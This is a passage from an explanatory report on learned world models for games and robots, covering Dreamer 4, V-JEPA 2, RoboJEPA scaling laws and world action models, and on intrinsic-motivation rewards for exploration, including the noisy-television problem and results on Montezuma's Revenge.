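3. **Practise on imagined sequences.** Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the cycle repeats. The reward predictor scores each step, and reinforcement learning improves the policy without running the game.

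An imagined sequence is short, so a value network estimates the reward that would come after its end. In the simplest version, the return from step $t$ of a sequence that ends at step $T$ is

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{T-t}v_T$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward, $v_T$ the value network's estimate for the last step, and $\gamma=0.997$. Dreamer 4 blends several such sums with different cut-off points. If the return is at least as high as the value network expected, training makes the action more likely, and otherwise less likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one it learned by imitation. This matters because a policy that practises in a flawed model can learn to exploit the flaws.

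### Diamonds from recorded play

Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood, craft a series of better pickaxes, smelt iron and dig.

OpenAI's VPT, from 2022, was the earlier agent that worked from the same kind of screen and controls. OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their actions, trained a network to infer actions from video, and used it to label 270,000 hours of YouTube footage. VPT then learned by imitation. A version that went on to practise in the game for 194,000 hours obtained diamonds, but the version trained only on recordings did not. Dreamer 4 used only the paid players' recordings, which total 2,541 hours, about 100 times less than the YouTube footage.

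Hafner and colleagues tested each agent for 1,000 hour-long episodes in random worlds. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which it obtained each item. The three middle columns show agents that only imitate. One starts from scratch, another from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and the third from Dreamer 4's world model.

| Item | Dreamer 4 | From world model | From Gemma 3 | From scratch | VPT |
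|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
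| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings, but it did so in only seven of 1,000 episodes. Even when it had made an iron pickaxe, it found a diamond only about one time in 40. The imitators found none, and the difference is probably real. If two agents were equally likely to succeed, one of them would get all seven diamonds only one time in 64.

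The iron pickaxe gives a firmer measure of what each part contributes. Starting from the world model instead of from scratch raised the success rate from 0.6% to 16.9%, so what the network learned from predicting video was evidently very useful for acting. This approach also beat Gemma 3, which had trained on far more data. Practice in imagination then raised the rate to 29.0% and cut the average time to the pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3, though it made almost no difference on the easy early items.

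The comparison with VPT makes the world model look somewhat better than it is. VPT received no instructions about which task to do next. An imitator trained from scratch on the paid players' recordings, also without instructions, made a crafting table in 63.8% of episodes and a stone pickaxe in 8.8%, well ahead of VPT. Better use of the recordings therefore explains part of the world model's lead.

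A separate experiment tested how many hours of video need a record of the player's actions. The researchers trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but withheld most of the actions. They scored its predictions on two measures of picture similarity, where 0% matched a model trained with no actions and 100% matched one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53% on the first measure and 75% on the second. With 100 hours, it scored 85% and 100%. In another test, the training data included actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model scored 76% on the first measure and 80% on the second in two very different-looking regions, for which it had trained only on unlabelled video.

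This is encouraging for robotics, because video is much more plentiful than records of motor commands. But the experiment measured predictions 16 frames ahead, less than a second of play. It didn't test whether an agent could find diamonds after training with 100 hours of actions.

### Where the predictions break down

A world model bases its predictions on its own earlier output, so small errors compound. If it makes a serious mistake in 1% of frames, a ten-second sequence at 20 frames a second has about a 13% chance of containing none. Developers can partly address this by not making the model predict more precisely than necessary. When a Pong player is about to miss the ball, it is hard to predict exactly which frame will lose the point, so EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps. Dreamer 4 uses a different prediction target to stop fine visual errors from accumulating.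 When generating video, it also adds a little noise to the earlier frames it works from, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in them.

A person also played inside Dreamer 4's model, which succeeded on 14 of 16 small tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The best competing model succeeded on five and tended to fill the scene with structures the player had never built. However, Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, so a furnace may be gone when a player returns after half a minute away. Objects in the inventory also sometimes change by themselves.

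The recordings also limit what the model can predict. When the researchers left out all video of one of the unusual regions, the model predicted it poorly. A model trained only on successful attempts may also predict success whatever the agent does. Dreamer 4 therefore learns to predict from the whole collection, even though it imitates only the useful parts. An agent with access to the game could collect what is missing, perhaps with curiosity as its reward, but one that trains only on recordings cannot check an imagined event against a real one.

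People still supply the goals. The rewards came from event records in the Minecraft data, and during the test a fixed list of 25 instructions led the agent from the first log to the diamond. The agent needed the list because future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.997 per action, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value, and one 20 minutes away for practically nothing. Hafner's group describes discovering intermediate goals automatically as future work. In a kitchen, someone would have to write the list and decide how to detect from camera images that each step is done.

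## Self-supervised prediction on real video and robot data

Self-supervised learning has plainly scaled in one domain, which is text. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in documents that people have already written. For each word, the error is

$$-\ln p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word that really came next and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives "floor" a probability of 0.5 after "the cup fell on the", its error is 0.69, and at 0.8 the error is 0.22. The average error falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the computation grow. A developer can therefore fit the curve to small models and forecast how good a large one will be before paying for it. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, write that this predictability "turns scaling from a gamble into a science".

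Physical action may not follow the same pattern. A language model's prediction of the next word is also its action, but a video of a hand lifting a cup doesn't show which commands a robot's motors would need to do the same. Zholus's group combined 23 public robot datasets and got only 6,692 hours of recordings that include the commands, whereas Meta had trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of ordinary video.

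### Dreamer on physical robots

*DayDreamer* (2022) applied the Dreamer method, which trains behaviour inside a learned world model, to physical robots without using a simulator. A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour. Two robot arms learned to pick up and place objects in 8 to 10 hours, using camera images and sparse rewards. *DayDreamer* used the same settings for walking, handling objects and navigation.

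An hour is less practice than Atari 100k allows for one game, so the data efficiency of world models carried over from games to robots. But these robots learned from scratch, and the results don't show what a robot could do with a task it hadn't practised. Learning another task would take more hours on the hardware, and according to *DayDreamer*, long training wears robots out and may require repairs.

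### V-JEPA 2: a million hours of watching, 62 hours of acting

A robot could avoid much of that practice if it learned how objects behave from other people's videos. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Meta. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", meaning the network predicts codes instead of pixels, as SPR does in Atari. The researchers hid patches of a video and trained the network to predict the codes of the missing patches, which let it ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

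They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, with 300 million weights, to predict how a robot's action would change the encoder's output. They trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a robot arm remotely. The recordings included failures, and the training used no rewards or task descriptions.

The finished system, V-JEPA 2-AC, has no policy network. It receives a picture of the desired result and searches for actions that lead there:

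$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\left\lVert \hat z_{T}(a_1,\dots,a_T)-z_{\text{goal}}\right\rVert_1$$

Here $\hat z_T$ is the code that the model predicts after $T$ actions, $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the code of the goal picture, and the bars add up the absolute differences between them. The search works as follows:

1. Draw several hundred random candidate actions and predict the result of each.
2. Keep the candidates whose predicted codes are closest to the goal, and draw a new batch that resembles them.
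3. After about ten rounds, carry out the first action of the best plan, take a new picture and start again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that also accepts goal images, after fine-tuning Octo on all of Droid. Each figure is the average over the two laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

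| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data and no practice in either room. The robot placed a box more often than it grasped one, even though placing includes grasping. One likely reason is that people gave it more help with placing. For pick-and-place, the robot received two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination, and it switched between them on a fixed schedule.

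The paper reports three limits. First, the camera often can't see the robot's base, so the model has to infer which way "left" is. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. Second, long plans are difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With only ten options per step, there are 100,000 five-step plans. Third, somebody has to supply a picture of the goal, though most people would rather give a robot an instruction in words.

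Planning is also slow, with V-JEPA 2-AC taking 16 seconds per action. Cosmos, an NVIDIA video-generating model adapted for comparison, took four minutes per action on the same graphics processor, even though it considered a tenth as many candidates. It never completed a pick-and-place task. These results support predicting codes rather than generating video when a planner has to compare hundreds of possible futures.

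Raising the number of training videos from 2 million to 22 million added 1.0 percentage point to the encoder's average accuracy on six tests of recognising what is in a picture or video. Growing the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion weights added 1.5 points. These gains are small, and because they measure only recognition, a developer could not use them to predict what a ten times larger model would do for a robot.

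### RoboJEPA: a scaling law for a robot's world model

Zholus and colleagues, several of whom had worked on V-JEPA 2, tried to answer that question in October 2026. Their 23 datasets contain about 2.9 million episodes from 12 robot platforms, including single arms, two-armed machines and humanoids. They froze one encoder, the newer V-JEPA 2.1, and trained predictors of eight sizes on top of it, from 22 million to 8 billion weights. They gave each predictor a starting image and nine recorded actions from a scene it had not seen, and measured how far its predicted codes were from the real ones.

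For the best model at each level of computation, the error followed

$$L(C)=A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}+E$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $L$ is the average prediction error over the nine steps.
- $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training.
- $E$ is the error that would remain however much computation the developer added.
- $A$ sets the overall size of the part of the error that computation can remove.
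- $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how fast that removable part shrinks.

With $\gamma=0$ this would be an ordinary power law, in which each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the removable error. If $\gamma$ is positive, that fraction grows with computation. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the removable error is $\alpha-2\gamma\ln C$, which becomes steeper as $C$ rises.

For recordings of real robots, the fitted values are $E=0.218$, $A=7.96\times10^{-19}$, $\alpha=1.91$ and $\gamma=0.02308$. They give an error of about 0.288 at $10^{20}$ operations, 0.256 at $10^{21}$, 0.234 at $10^{22}$ and 0.223 at $10^{23}$. The last tenfold increase removes about two-thirds of the error above the floor $E$, but this lowers the total by less than 5%. Beyond $10^{23}$, which is close to what the largest model used, more computation could lower the total by only about 2%. Zholus and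 colleagues also conclude that more computation will bring little further improvement on this data, and they expect further progress to need more, and more varied, recordings.

To test the law's forecasts, the researchers fitted it only to models with up to 2 billion weights, then compared its predictions with the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. The predictions were off by an average of 0.0006 for real robots and 0.0014 for simulated kitchens, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0037 for an ordinary power law.

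That is a proper test of extrapolation, but the group tried four formulas and chose the one that best predicted the large models, so those models helped to select the law as well as test it. Testing the law on a still larger model would give cleaner evidence. The floor $E$ also depends on the formula. For the simulated kitchens, it is 0.075 under the ordinary power law and 0.171 under the chosen law.

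### From lower error to completed tasks

Lower prediction error is useful only if it lets the robot do more. The researchers tested this first in simulated kitchens that the models had not seen in training, where abilities appeared in a fairly natural order. Models began to move the arm to a chosen position at around $10^{20}$ training operations, and to do so while holding an object at around $3\times10^{20}$. Success at steering around a coffee machine rose sharply at about $10^{21}$. The hardest task was pushing a bag of flour across the counter. Only models trained with more than $10^{22}$ operations succeeded, and these had 2, 4 or 8 billion weights. A processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second would take about 290 days to do $10^{22}$ operations.

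The pushing test was lenient, however. The target was only 10 to 15 centimetres away, and an attempt counted as a success if the bag moved towards it.

Better predictions did not automatically produce better plans either. The researchers first trained the models to predict two steps ahead from their own output, and on the coffee-machine task a model with 300 million weights did better than one with a billion. Planning improved consistently with model size only after they changed the last phase of training so that models predicted ten steps ahead and saw sharper images. The same change lowered $E$, so the "irreducible" error depends on the training method and is not a fixed limit. Because the longer predictions and sharper images were introduced together, it's unclear how much each contributed.

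The final test used a real robot arm on a table. Each model received only a picture of the final state, without the intermediate pictures that V-JEPA 2-AC had for pick-and-place.

| Weights | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% | 16% |
| 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% | 17% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
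| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% | 38% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% | 37% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% | 48% |

The average success rate rises with almost every increase in model size, and grasping and lifting clearly improve. Small models often opened the gripper by accident and rarely recovered from a bad approach, while large ones could try again. The evidence of improvement in pick-and-place is much weaker. The paper gives 30 attempts per model and task, although one reported success rate, 2%, isn't possible with 30 attempts. The rise from 17% to 27% in pick-and-place could easily be chance, because eight successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate between 12% and 46%.

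The researchers also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model that follows written instructions. It scored 53% on pick-and-place but only 5% on grasping and 0% on lifting. They suspect that its fine-tuning data rarely contained the word "lift". They caution against a direct comparison because pictures and sentences are different kinds of instruction, but a planner that works from pictures doesn't depend on which words were common in its fine-tuning data.

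### One encoder that scaled and one that didn't

The project first used the original V-JEPA 2 encoder, but predictors above a certain size often collapsed, and adding data made training unstable. With V-JEPA 2.1, the same approach scaled smoothly. The scaling law has therefore been shown only for predictors on top of one frozen encoder, not for world models in general.

Zholus's group hypothesises that the difference arises because fine spatial detail matters more to a robot's world model than a general grasp of physics. In published tests, the two encoders are almost equally good at recognising actions and objects, but the newer one is far better at estimating distances and at identifying which object each part of an image belongs to (47.9% against 24.4% on a standard measure). It scores lower, at 58.8% against 66.0%, on a test of intuitive physics, which checks whether a model detects impossible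 events. The encoders also differ in size and training, so nobody has yet isolated the cause.

### Predicting the video and the action together

Planning by search is slow because the model has to predict thousands of futures for every move. Several groups in 2026 built models that predict one future and the actions that lead to it. *From World Models to World Action Models*, a 2026 tutorial, calls them world action models and describes several designs. One uses a video model to predict the next stage of the task and a separate network to compute the movements, so each can train on its own kind of data. Another trains a single model to do both.

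DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, developed at NVIDIA, is a single model with 14 billion weights. It starts from a network that had already learned to generate video from web footage. In simplified notation, it learns

$$p(o',a\mid o,c)=p(o'\mid o,c)\;p(a\mid o,o')$$

where $o$ is the video so far, $c$ the written instruction, $o'$ the video to come and $a$ the robot's actions. The first factor imagines the task being done, and the second infers which movements would produce that video. After each short burst of movement, the system replaces its imagined frames with real camera images, so errors in the picture don't build up as they do in a long imagined sequence.

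Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of robot data. On new tasks and in new environments, physical robots using DreamZero made, on average, more than twice as much progress as those using the best vision-language-action models. Ye and colleagues argue that vision-language-action models learn from still images and text, so they may learn what a shoelace is but not what untying one looks like. Training on varied recordings also worked better than training on the same number of hours of repeated tasks. After further engineering, DreamZero could produce about seven bursts of action a second, whereas RoboJEPA took several seconds to produce each plan.

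After training on one type of robot, DreamZero could also adapt to another with 30 minutes of unstructured practice data and still follow instructions for new tasks. In a separate test, 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or other robots, with no record of actions, improved its performance on unseen tasks by a relative 42%. This is some of the best evidence that watching video can help a robot act. However, the main comparison measures partial progress, and doubling a low score can still leave most tasks unfinished.

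The tutorial says that in these designs, the goals of generating a detailed picture and choosing a precise movement may conflict. *ZimaBlue* (2026) adds that many joint models predict images and movements over the same short period, although a robot may need to imagine a whole task while correcting its grip several times a second. *Zero-WAM* (2026) addresses unfamiliar tasks by including a video of a person doing the task in the model's input, which is in-context learning with a demonstration instead of text.

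V-JEPA Policy uses the same frozen encoder as RoboJEPA but predicts future codes and actions jointly, with only 0.9 billion weights in total. *V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) compares two ways of improving the model. Training for longer on the same demonstrations raised success on a simulated test with altered conditions from 79.25% to 81.64%. Training the predictor first on Droid videos and their written instructions, without action records, raised it to 91.50%. On two real tasks that needed both arms, this pretraining raised average success from 45% to 80%. These results agree with the forecast from RoboJEPA's law that new data will soon help more than additional computation on old data.

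### A million hours of human video

In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a world action model trained on over a million hours of first-person human video. The company says that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour and has not plateaued.

The newsletter topicqueue reports in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that Dyna trained versions of a model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of human video, then gave them some robot training and tested them on 14 tasks. Their combined scores were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, respectively. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours, then jumped to 90% at 1 million.

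The four scores rise by 8, 17 and 8 percentage points, which supports a steady improvement, but four scores are too few to establish a law. The result on the key task is also hard to reconcile with the description "smoothly". If that task was one of the 14 and the combined score is a plain average, it alone contributed more than six of the last eight percentage points. RoboJEPA's pushing task showed a similar threshold, so a smooth average may be a poor guide to when a robot will learn a particular skill. Dyna reported these figures itself, and an independent test on other robots would make them much more persuasive.

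### Beyond the prepared table

Developers can now forecast how prediction error on recorded robot data will fall, at least with a suitable encoder, and performance on short tabletop tasks improves as the error falls. There is far less evidence for long tasks in unprepared places. An attempt on RoboJEPA's real arm lasted 20 steps, and pick-and-place with V-JEPA 2-AC lasted 18. People made the goal picture for each RoboJEPA task by moving the arm through a set motion and placing the object in position by hand, but a robot asked to tidy a kitchen would have no photograph of the finished result to work from.

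Long chores are difficult even if every step is familiar. At the 67% success rate of the largest RoboJEPA model, a robot would complete a chore that required ten grasps in a row about 2% of the time without retries. To complete 90% of such chores, it would need to succeed at about 99% of its grasps. The scaling law can't be used to estimate when a model would reach 99% or what budget it would need, because the law describes the error in predicted codes over nine steps.

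DreamZero's tests in new environments come closest to an ordinary home or workplace, but they are difficult to compare with the others because each group used its own tasks and measures of success, and often different robots. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists fragmented evaluation and compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent problems.

Like Dreamer 4, most of these systems learn from recordings alone. The *DayDreamer* robots gathered their own experience, but people had defined the rewards for their tasks.

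## Rewarding an agent for exploring

An agent that has no reward to follow needs some other reason to choose one action over another. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, compare two students. One does her mathematics homework because it interests her, so her motivation is intrinsic, while her classmate does it for the grade, so his is extrinsic. A common method adds an agent's extrinsic reward $e_t$, such as a game score, to its intrinsic reward $i_t$:

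$$r_t=e_t+\beta\,i_t$$

where $\beta$ sets how much exploring is worth compared with scoring.

The extra reward matters most in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. Suppose only one sequence of ten joystick actions led to the first point. There are $18^{10}$ sequences of that length, or about 3.6 trillion, and trying them all at 15 actions a second would take 75,000 years. A programmer could instead add small rewards along the way, but as Aubret and colleagues note, this takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong. For example, a programmer who wants to reward an agent for getting closer to the exit of a maze must first work out the shortest path.

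### Ways to measure novelty

The simplest signal counts how often the agent has been in a situation $s$ and pays it

$$\beta\,i(s)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $N(s)$ includes the current visit. The first visit earns $\beta$ and the 100th earns $\beta/10$. An agent that enters the same room 100 times collects about 18.6$\beta$ in total, whereas one that enters 100 different rooms collects 100$\beta$.

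Plain counting fails on a game screen, because an agent rarely sees exactly the same pixels twice. One solution is the pseudo-count, which Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) describe in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. A model estimates how probable each screen is, and the pseudo-count depends on how much that estimate rises after the model trains on the screen once more:

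$$\hat N(s)=\frac{\rho(s)}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)}$$

where $\rho$ is the probability before the extra training and $\rho'$ the probability after it. If the probability doubles, the screen was new to the model and its pseudo-count is 1. If it rises by only 1%, the pseudo-count is 100.

Another signal is prediction error. The agent predicts what will follow its action, and a bad prediction earns a large reward. The intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, makes the prediction in codes instead of pixels:

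$$i_t=\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the code of the next screen and $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the predicted code. The encoder is trained to infer which action the agent took between two screens, so training does little to make it record things that the agent's actions don't affect, such as clouds moving in the background.

Random network distillation, or RND, uses a stranger kind of prediction. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They give a network random weights and never train it, so it turns each screen into arbitrary numbers, but always the same numbers for the same screen. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent visits. The reward is its error:

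$$i_t=\lVert\hat f(s_t)-f(s_t)\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the random network and $\hat f$ the one in training. The numbers mean nothing, but the second network is usually worse at reproducing them for unfamiliar screens. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits by training a network mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new ones.

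An agent can also train several models of what its actions do and seek out situations where they disagree. With $K$ models, the reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$i_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert f_k(s_t,a_t)-\bar f(s_t,a_t)\rVert^2$$

where $\bar f$ is their average prediction. If three models predict that a push will move a mug by 2, 5 and 8 centimetres, the variance is 6. After enough pushes they should all predict about the same distance, and the reward disappears.

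Learning progress rewards improvement in the agent's predictions:

$$i_t=L(\theta_{\text{old}})-L(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

where $L$ is the error on the same experience before and after an update. Things that the agent already predicts perfectly earn nothing, and neither do things it will never learn to predict. According to Burda and colleagues, such measures tend to need too much computation to use on a large scale.

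### The noisy television

Suppose a maze contains a television that shows one of two pictures at random, labelled 0 and 1. The best prediction of the next picture is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. A door elsewhere in the maze might give an error of 1 when it first opens, but the agent soon learns what the door does. After that, the door gives no reward while the television still gives 0.25 per step, so an agent that maximises prediction error will stay at the television.

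RND avoids this particular trap because the second network receives the picture as input. It doesn't have to predict which picture comes next, and it can learn the right numbers for both. The table shows what should happen to each reward after the agent spends a long time in front of two kinds of television.

| Signal | Two pictures in random order | Endless new static |
|---|---|---|
| Exact visit count | Falls towards zero | Stays at its maximum |
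| Prediction error | Stays high | Stays high |
| RND | Falls towards zero | Falls only if the network copes with unseen static |
| Disagreement | Falls towards zero | Falls once all models predict the average |
| Learning progress | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |

Exact counting fails on static because static can form so many different pictures. Even a screen of 10 by 10 black or white dots can show about $10^{30}$. ICM ignores static that the agent can't influence, but the problem would return if the agent had a remote control, because the picture would help to reveal which button the agent pressed.

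Prediction errors in real networks are harder to interpret than those in the table. Burda and colleagues list four causes: too little experience, randomness, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict correctly, and training that fails to find the best weights. Only the first indicates that exploring would help. RND avoids errors caused by randomness or an inadequate model, but training can still fail to find the best weights for its second network.

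### What a perfect explorer would choose

Random noise can attract even an agent that maximises its reward perfectly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* with an imaginary machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a colourful display, and keeping the display. The display responds to button presses according to a partly random rule that the agent already knows, so the agent has nothing to learn from it.

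The researchers trained no agents. They calculated which choice would earn the most under each reward:

- With their version of the count bonus, the agent skips the inspection whenever scoring lasts at least 64 steps, because the display keeps producing a greater variety of observations.
- With a reward for surprising observations, it also skips the inspection.
- Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what it will observe, favours the display too, because the buttons control the digits on it.
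- With a reward for expected information gain, or how much the agent's uncertainty about the machine should shrink, it inspects, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Rewarding an agent for changing its beliefs can also fail, because some measures of change give more reward for learning less. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four yes-or-no facts. The agent can learn all four facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the worlds' probabilities, learning all four at once raises one world from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the rest to 0, for a reward of 15/16 + 15/16, or 1.875. Learning a single fact halves the number of possible worlds and gives a reward of 1, so learning three in a row gives 3. Information gain gives more reward for learning all four facts (4 bits)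 than for learning three (3 bits).

Viteri and colleagues also prove that total information gain rewards every genuine improvement in exploration if the agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds and gives each a nonzero probability. This strongly supports total information gain as a goal, but it is less useful in a kitchen, where nobody can list the possible worlds and a network can only approximate the calculation.

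In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) describes a similar weakness of empowerment, which can keep an agent in a small area from which it can reach many different states. Belikov suggests combining objectives that fail in different ways and proposes experiments to test this.

### The record on Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers began adding these rewards to Atari agents soon after DQN failed at the game. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) added a prediction-error bonus to DQN on 14 games. The agents learned significantly faster than with random exploration, but the bonus lowered the score on Q\*bert. The game's appearance changed too much for the predictor to keep up, so almost every screen earned about the same bonus.

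The best-known advance was RND. Burda and colleagues combined it with PPO and ran 128 copies of Montezuma's Revenge in parallel, for a total of 1.97 billion frames. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished the level. They reported that it was the first to beat average human performance without using human demonstrations or the game's internal state. At normal speed, those frames would take about 380 days to play, roughly 90 times the 100 hours allowed in the Metaculus question about this game.

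Agents trained without access to the score consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. With the best settings, four of five runs reached 6,700 points at some stage, because an agent needs keys and other objects to get to new rooms, and collecting them earns points. The agents didn't keep scoring at that level, since picking up the same key stopped being novel.

If intrinsic reward ends at "game over", an agent avoids a dangerous jump even when there may be a new room on the other side. Burda's group therefore let the expected intrinsic reward continue into the next game. They couldn't do the same with the game's points, because an agent might then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The agent estimates the two kinds of future reward separately and adds the estimates.

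RND's average scores also rose as the number of parallel games increased. The largest runs used 16 billion frames, or about eight and a half years of play.

Never Give Up, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, rewards an agent with the product of two novelty scores. One compares the current screen with earlier screens from the same playthrough, and the other uses RND to compare it with everything the agent has seen in its lifetime. The first score resets with each playthrough, so the agent still has a reason to cross familiar rooms to reach unfamiliar ones. DeepMind then built on Never Give Up to make Agent57, the first agent to beat the human tester on all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

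Go-Explore, from Uber, keeps a list of places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Its original version returned by restoring a saved state of the emulator, so it didn't have to get past the same traps again. Restoring saved states makes its results on Montezuma's Revenge hard to compare with RND's, and can't be done on a robot.

### The same bonuses on other games

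So much work on Montezuma's Revenge might have produced methods that suit only that game. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested this by adding several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and training it for 200 million frames per game. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as had become common, and used the same settings on the other games.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly helped. Random exploration did poorly, while agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. The best pseudo-count method scored about 5,000, as high as the newer bonuses.

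The advantage mostly disappeared on the other games. On five of six hard-exploration games, agents with bonuses did about as well as an agent that occasionally takes a random action, and on Gravitar that simple agent was clearly better. The researchers suspect that earlier progress on such games came more from better learning algorithms than from better exploration. They also tested the agents on five games that the Atari platform's creators had set aside for tuning, four of which need little exploration. Pseudo-counts lowered performance on all of those games except Seaquest, while ICM and RND only matched random exploration.

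It makes sense that an exploration bonus can hurt performance on easy games, because it changes the agent's objective. An agent that already earns points steadily may leave a good position to look at something new.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages RND because it used only the basic bonus, without the separate estimates of future reward, and a tenth as many frames as Burda's main experiments. RND might well do better on these games with more training. Even so, the results are good evidence that a bonus's success on Montezuma's Revenge is a poor predictor of its value elsewhere.

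### Exploring first, learning the task later

Exploration may be more useful for building a world model that the agent can use for later tasks. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues tested 24 intrinsic rewards for this purpose in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (November 2026). They trained an agent based on Dreamer 3 with each reward, letting it explore without a task. They then measured how well the agent did a task after practising only inside its own model, and how fast it improved with real practice.

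The rewards fall into three families. Curiosity rewards, such as RND, disagreement and Never Give Up, depend on prediction. Entropy rewards favour situations unlike most the agent has visited. Competency rewards favour actions or skills whose results are easy to tell apart.

On 25 tasks with simulated bodies, many agents that had explored for a million steps did as well as agents trained on the task itself. Craftax, a simple game of gathering materials and making tools, was much harder. After five million steps of exploration, the best agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task, and many entropy and competency rewards gave no benefit. Curiosity rewards did best overall as a group, but the best single reward depended on the environment and on what the agent could observe.

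Never Give Up did best in Craftax. After five million steps of exploration and 500,000 steps of practice on the task, its agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch needed 3.11 million steps to catch up, which is still fewer than the 5.5 million the exploring agent used in total. If exploration helped equally with every later task, the exploring agent would use fewer steps in total over two or more tasks.

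More elaborate rewards weren't reliably better. Across nine settings, plain prediction error gave an average gain of 17.7% and ICM gave 12.8%. RND gave 20.1%, and adding Never Give Up's memory of the current game raised that to 23.8%.

In Craftax, agents that practised longer inside the model, for 500,000 updates, improved less when they returned to the real game. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model simulates familiar situations accurately but represents the steps needed for further progress poorly, so longer practice makes the agent stick to what it already knows. They worked entirely in simulation and left for future work the question of whether such models help real robots.

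### GameBoyWorlds

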